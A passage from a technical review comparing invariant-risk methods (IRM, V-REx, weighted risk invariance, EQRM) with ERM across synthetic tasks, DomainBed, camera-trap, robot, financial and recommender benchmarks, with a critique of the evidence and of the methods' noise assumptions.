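Wong and colleagues first tested the method on a simple classification problem with one stable and one unstable feature. The label is 1 if the stable feature plus standard normal noise is positive, so examples with a stable feature near zero are the hardest to classify. This feature has a standard deviation of 2 in one training domain and ½ in the other, so the best rule based on it is wrong 15% of the time in the first domain and 35% in the second. The unstable feature also predicts the label well in training, but its link with the label reverses in the test domain.

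With 10,000 examples per domain, weighted risk invariance learned a boundary that depended almost entirely on the stable feature, while V-REx and IRM still relied on the unstable one. The penalty weights were chosen by eye to make each method look as invariant as possible. The weight for V-REx was only 1 because larger values led to absurd solutions.

In a larger simulation, with ten stable and ten unstable features, the advantage was smaller. When the stable features had the same distribution in every domain, weighted risk invariance scored 55.9% and V-REx 52.5%. The lead was 3.9 points when the means of the stable features differed slightly between domains, but it was smaller at every larger shift, and at the largest V-REx led 56.8% to 56.1%. Most of the differences were within the reported errors. Correcting for covariate shift cannot explain a lead that exists without such a shift. The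 same doubt applies to the digit results, where weighted risk invariance led V-REx by almost 8 points even when the mix of digits was the same in every domain.

### The density has to be learned

The weights depend on the density of the stable features, which the method itself is meant to find. Wong and colleagues therefore alternate between training the predictor with the density models fixed and training one density model per domain with the predictor fixed. The density models take the predictor's current features as input, so the weights should come to depend on the stable features as the predictor drops the others.

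This procedure can fail by setting all the densities to nearly zero, which makes the penalty vanish for every predictor. Adding the average negative logarithm of the density to the objective discourages this. The size of the penalty also varies a lot during training, which makes it hard to choose a good value of λ. There is no proof that the procedure converges.

The method worked in a two-feature regression problem where an exact formula gave the density of the current features. The coefficient on the unstable feature went to zero even when training started with all the weight on that feature. When networks estimated the densities instead, they were accurate mainly where the domains overlapped.

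Density estimation is much harder for images. On Colored MNIST, Wong and colleagues tested whether the learned density was lower for mirrored digits, which are absent from the training data. A score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect detection. The learned density scored 0.595, compared with 0.565 for the confidence of an IRM-trained network. Its advantage is smaller than its standard error of 0.039, so the learned density captured only roughly which shapes are common.

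### When the label is 0 or 1

IRM's main theoretical advantage over V-REx is that it allows the noise in Y to differ between domains as long as the conditional mean stays the same. This advantage disappears in classification. As in the two-bit model, the mean of a binary label determines its whole distribution, so the noise at a given input cannot change unless the mean does.

Suppose careful annotators flip 10% of the digit labels in one training domain, and careless annotators flip 30% in the other. The probability that an image of a 7 has label 1 is then 0.9 in the first domain and 0.7 in the second. Shape violates IRM's condition because this probability changes, and V-REx's because the error rate changes. With labels coded as −1 and 1, the best multiple of the shape feature is 0.8 in the first domain and 0.4 in the second. Zero is the only multiple that satisfies either method's condition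 in both domains.

If colour matches the final label 85% of the time in both training domains, it satisfies both conditions, so strict V-REx and strict IRM both choose it. In the corresponding regression problem, where only the noise in Y changes, V-REx picks the effect but IRM can still find the cause. Weighted risk invariance does not help with the careless annotators either, because it assumes that the label has the same distribution given the stable features in every domain.

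The same argument applies to more than two classes, because the class probabilities fully specify the label's distribution. The noise can change without the mean changing only for outcomes such as blood pressure or price, whose mean does not determine their spread. In classification, IRM can still tolerate some domains being harder than others when they contain more of the hard inputs, as in the shifted digit task.

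## Benchmarks and applied data with no known causal answer

Researchers built the data for the simulations and coloured-digit tasks, so they knew which features a predictor should use. Nobody knows the causal predictor for ordinary photographs, company accounts or shopping records, so researchers can only measure how well each method predicts, usually in a domain not used in training. Most users care about predictive performance, but it is weak evidence on whether a method's assumptions hold.

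### DomainBed

Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote the original IRM paper, released the DomainBed benchmark in 2020 to compare methods on equal terms. Each of its datasets has pictures of the same classes from several domains. PACS, for example, has photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. A method is trained on all the domains except one and tested on that one, and each domain is left out in turn. Every method gets the same number of random trials, usually 20, to find good settings. The standard rule is to pick the trial with the highest accuracy on held-out pictures from the training domains. Under these conditions, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method reliably beat ERM.

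Eastwood and colleagues listed these percentage accuracies in 2022. The last column is the average over the first four datasets. CORAL, which makes the covariances of the learned features similar across domains, belongs to neither family.

| Method | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | All five | Without DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
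| IRM | 78.5 | 83.5 | 64.3 | 47.6 | 33.9 | 61.6 | 68.5 |
| V-REx | 78.3 | 84.9 | 66.4 | 46.4 | 33.6 | 61.9 | 69.0 |
| EQRM | 77.8 | 86.5 | 67.5 | 47.8 | 41.0 | 64.1 | 69.9 |
| CORAL | 78.8 | 86.2 | 68.7 | 47.6 | 41.5 | 64.6 | 70.3 |

IRM and V-REx score 1.7 and 1.4 points below ERM on average, but nearly all of this gap comes from DomainNet. Their standard errors there are almost 3 points, compared with 0.1 for ERM, so some runs with a penalty probably failed badly. On the other four datasets, the three methods score within about half a point of each other.

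Wong and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 using features from a network already trained with ERM. They chose settings by accuracy in the test domain, which should favour methods that are hard to tune. ERM averaged 62.0%, V-REx 61.0% and IRM 60.1%. DomainNet again accounted for all of V-REx and IRM's shortfall, and without it all three methods average between 69.2% and 69.6%. Wong and colleagues' own method, weighted risk invariance, averaged 62.5% across all five datasets. They describe the performances as similar.

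Accuracy depends far more on the test domain than on the method. In an earlier experiment on PACS by Krueger and colleagues, V-REx scored 89.6% on photographs and 59.6% on sketches, while ERM scored 89.4% and 58.4%.

Two comparisons from 2026 again used planted features, and the ranking of the methods changed with the task. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, compared IRM with ERM, but not V-REx, on synthetic pictures of dogs against misleading backgrounds. IRM scored 93.0% on the easy version, compared with 91.0% for ERM, but only 64.7% on the hard version, where ERM scored 77.4%. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, tested both IRM and V-REx on coloured digits. With the usual training domains, V-REx scored 28.0% in the test domain and IRM 15.2%. When colour carried no information in the second training domain,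 IRM scored 57.4% and V-REx 49.4%. V-REx was within 0.3 points of ERM both times, so its penalty probably had little effect. In earlier experiments with carefully timed penalties, IRM and V-REx had both reached about 70% on the original task.

### Risk across camera traps

Avoiding very bad results in a few domains is closer to the aim of risk-invariance methods than achieving a good average, but an average over four test domains cannot show whether a method does this. Eastwood and colleagues therefore used iWildCam, from the WILDS collection of datasets with naturally occurring distribution shifts. The task is to identify 182 animal species in pictures from automatic cameras. Each camera is a domain, with 243 for training and 48 for testing.

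The table shows how the risk varies across the test cameras.

| Method | Mean | Median | 0.75-quantile | 0.9-quantile | 0.99-quantile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.25 | 2.73 | 4.99 | 5.25 |
| IRM | 1.53 | 1.24 | 1.86 | 2.36 | 6.95 | 7.46 |
| Worst-case training | 1.73 | 1.65 | 2.18 | 3.36 | 5.29 | 5.54 |
| EQRM, α = 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 1.71 | 2.15 | 4.04 | 4.11 |
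| EQRM, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 1.81 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.30 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 3.55 |

EQRM with a high α outperforms ERM and IRM in every column. IRM improves on ERM at the 0.75- and 0.9-quantiles, but does worse at the typical camera and much worse at the hardest ones. There are 48 test cameras, so the last two columns depend on only the two worst. The figures have no error estimates. Eastwood and colleagues did not run V-REx on this dataset, so EQRM is the only risk-invariance method in the comparison.

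EQRM's lead does not show that equal risks are the right condition, because its risks at α = 0.99 still range from 0.12 to 3.55. The method lowered the highest risks without making risk equal across cameras. It also beats ERM on the mean, which it does not directly minimise. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or that the test cameras may be systematically harder than the training ones. Another possible reason is that ERM pools all the pictures, so cameras with many pictures count most, whereas EQRM starts from the average loss at each camera.

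They also tested the methods on a molecule dataset, OGB-MolPCBA, with 44,930 training domains and 43,793 test domains. ERM had the lowest mean risk (0.051, against 0.053 for EQRM at α = 0.99), but its highest risk was 16.0, compared with 7.2 for EQRM. A domain contains only 3.6 molecules on average, so chance strongly affects each domain's measured risk. The published quantiles for IRM on this dataset are identical to those on iWildCam, apparently through a copying error. These quantiles cannot be correct, because IRM's listed mean of 0.073 is below its listed minimum of 0.098.

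### Simulated robots and company accounts

Krueger and colleagues also compared the methods on simulated robots that learn by trial and error. Part of the network predicts the next three rewards from what the robot observes and the actions it will take. The robot observes its true state with added noise, along with a noise-free copy of one or two state variables multiplied by a factor. The factor is 1 or 2 in the training domains and 3 in the test domain. The copy is more informative than the noisy state, but its relation to the reward changes with the factor.

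Krueger and colleagues tuned the penalty weight and its timing on one task, balancing a pole on a cart, and then ran two other tasks ten times each. V-REx did better than IRM and ERM. They again added the misleading feature themselves, but the covariate shift and unequal noise came from randomness in the robot's actions and surroundings. They conclude that V-REx gained more from robustness to covariate shift than it lost through unequal noise.

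They did not measure how much the noise differed between domains, but it probably differed little. The multiplying factor changes neither the robot's physics nor its rewards, so the reward is equally predictable from the true state in both training domains, unless the robot visits different states in each.

Their other applied test uses company accounts from 2014 to 2018. A network uses 37 financial indicators to predict whether a company's value will rise or fall in the following year. Each year is a domain, and each task uses three years for training, one for deciding when to stop training and one for testing, which gives 20 tasks. The average accuracy was 54.6% for ERM, 55.3% for IRM and 55.5% for V-REx, with a spread of about 5 points across tasks. On individual tasks, IRM and V-REx often differed substantially from ERM but hardly at all from each other. The 20 tasks reuse the same five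 years, so they provide much less evidence than 20 independent tests.

### Shopping behaviours as domains

In *RMBRec* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the domains are kinds of behaviour in online shops, such as viewing a product, adding it to a cart and buying it. The recommender system learns from all of them but must predict purchases. Its training objective includes the V-REx penalty on the losses for each behaviour.

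Cai and colleagues report that this penalty consistently did better than two variants of IRM. Removing it from the full system lowered the share of users whose held-out purchase appeared in the top ten recommendations by 9.6%, 12.2% and 5.7% on three datasets. Removing another component, which aligns each user's representation across behaviours, lowered that share by 25% to 30%.

The result is useful for designing recommenders, but it is only loosely relevant to the two families' assumptions. Purchases are among the training domains, so the system never has to predict in a new domain. The outcome also differs between domains, because viewing a product is not the same event as buying it. The causal theorems require one fixed mechanism to produce both, and there is no reason to expect that here. Cai and colleagues describe the V-REx penalty as an efficient approximation to IRM, but the two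 methods' conditions can select opposite predictors when noise differs between domains.

### Why accuracy does not test the assumptions

If V-REx beats IRM on one of these datasets, its model may rely on the causes of Y or on a reliable effect of Y, or the penalty may have reduced overfitting. These possibilities would lead to different predictions in a domain where someone intervenes on the effects of Y, but the benchmarks are not known to include such a domain. A tie is also hard to interpret, because both penalties may have worked or neither may have.

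Most of these tasks are also unsuited to testing the central disagreement. DomainBed, iWildCam and the company accounts have categorical outcomes, like the coloured digits, so the noise at a given input cannot change while the conditional mean stays fixed. The methods' assumptions can still diverge if some domains contain more of the hard inputs, but nobody has measured whether any domains do. A better test would be to predict the percentage change in a company's value instead of its direction, because the spread of that change could differ between years while its mean stayed the same.

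The small number of domains is another limit. A DomainBed dataset has four or six, and one is held out for testing, so V-REx computes its variance from only three or five training risks. The theorems for linear models often need more domains than misleading features, and a photograph can contain many such features.

Tuning can also matter more than the choice of penalty, as it did on coloured digits. Even if a benchmark gives every method the same number of trials, a method that works only within a narrow range of settings will do worse than one that works with almost any settings. Such a comparison fairly measures how practical a method is, but it does not test whether the penalty's target is correct.

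### Why ERM keeps up

Researchers have proposed several explanations for ERM's strong results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz emphasised model selection, because much of the apparent advantage of ERM's rivals disappears once ERM is implemented and tuned as carefully as they are. Wang, Wu and Zhang argued in 2024 that benchmarks have too few training domains for any method to generalise well. Zheng and Teng object that this can explain poor results but not why ERM sometimes does well with few domains. Eastwood and colleagues argue that better methods offer gains, but that average accuracy hides them. Their camera-trap results support this, though mainly for their own method.

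The way the methods work suggests two more explanations. The model may have memorised the training data, which would make both penalties vanish. Or the label may depend on the whole image in the same way in every domain, in which case ERM already targets the right predictor.

Zheng and Teng offer a different explanation, that ERM does well when the training domains differ strongly from one another. Their main example is the three-variable model, in which ERM's weight on the effect is

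(average s_Y) / (average s_Y + average s₂),

where s_Y and s₂ are again the noise variances of Y and its effect. (Zheng and Teng average the weights fitted in each domain, which gives slightly different numbers from ERM on pooled data.) They fix s_Y at 1 and compare three domains, with s₂ = 1, 2 and 3, with thirty domains in which s₂ runs from 1 to 30. The weight on the effect falls from 0.33 to 0.06, so ERM comes close to the causal predictor.

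Only the average of s₂ matters, not its shift across domains, so thirty identical domains with s₂ = 15.5 would give exactly the same weight. If s_Y ran from 1 to 30 instead and s₂ stayed at 1, the domains would also differ greatly, but ERM would put a weight of 0.94 on the effect. Zheng and Teng exclude this case by requiring the noise in Y to be the same in every domain, so their argument needs domain homoskedasticity, just as V-REx does.

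Their coloured-digit experiment has a similar problem. To increase the shift, they reduced the share of digits whose colour matches the label from 80% to 50% in one training domain, and ERM's test accuracy rose from 28.3% to 49.5%. But this change also lowered the average reliability of colour in training from 85% to 70%, below the 75% reliability of shape. Using colour therefore did less to reduce ERM's training error, whether or not the domains differed.

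They also give a theorem for noise-free labels. It states that the share of the E training domains in which a predictor is far from the correct labelling is, with high probability, at most

1 − (α + log 2)/log(E − 1)

plus a sampling term that shrinks as E grows. Here α is an upper limit on the divergence between any two domains, and it must not exceed log((E − 1)/2). The bound gets tighter as α rises, which Zheng and Teng take to mean that larger shifts help. However, domains that barely differ also satisfy a high upper limit, so the bound does not depend on the actual shift. The theorem also covers every predictor in the model class, including one that is wrong in all the domains, so it cannot hold as stated.

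The degree of shift may still matter, since nearly identical domains provide little signal for a penalty to use. Zheng and Teng tested their explanation only on synthetic data and acknowledge that the degree of shift is usually unknown in practice. It is therefore still unclear whether their explanation accounts for the DomainBed results.

### Measuring the noise in each domain

Practitioners can check part of the equal-risk assumption before choosing a method. For a yes-or-no label, they could ask two people to label the same examples independently. If each person answers "yes" to an example with probability p, they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of the label. Half the disagreement rate in a domain therefore estimates the lowest squared error any predictor could reach there. Disagreement rates of 10% and 15% would imply minimum errors of 0.05 and 0.075,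 and about 1,000 double-labelled examples per domain would be enough to distinguish these rates. For a numerical outcome, half the average squared difference between two measurements estimates the variance of the measurement error.

Large differences between domains in how often repeated labels disagree would be a warning against V-REx, but similar disagreement rates would not prove that its assumption holds. Repeated labels measure only labelling noise. For example, two readings of a patient's blood pressure show how imprecise the instrument is, but not how much blood pressure varies between patients with the same values of its causes. Measuring that variation requires knowing the causes. Annotators may also make the same mistakes, which makes the labels look more reliable than they are.

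None of the comparisons above includes such a measurement. Wong and colleagues suggest that V-REx may do well on the DomainBed datasets where its noise assumption holds, but they did not check which ones those are. Cai and colleagues come closest. They calculate the share of purchases accompanied by another behaviour and treat a low share as a sign of noise. On the TMall dataset, the share for adding to a cart is only 0.0012, and leaving this behaviour out improved the top-ten hit rate by 22.3%.

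That ratio is low mainly because the behaviour is rare. TMall has 1,996 cart records and 287,158 purchases, so the ratio could not exceed 0.007 even if every cart record had led to a purchase. A ratio of 0.0012 corresponds to about 345 cart records, or 17% of the total. The ratio therefore cannot distinguish noisy behaviour from rare behaviour, and the improvement may come from removing a domain with very little data.

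Researchers could also add mean-zero random noise to a numerical outcome in one training domain, which would leave the outcome's conditional mean unchanged but raise the causal predictor's risk. If the theory is right, V-REx should lose accuracy as the noise grows and IRM should be less affected. Cai and colleagues did something similar on another dataset, where they randomly added or removed up to half of the viewing and cart records. Their system lost less accuracy than three other recommenders, but they compared complete systems, so the experiment does not show how the V-REx and IRM penalties respond to unequal noise.
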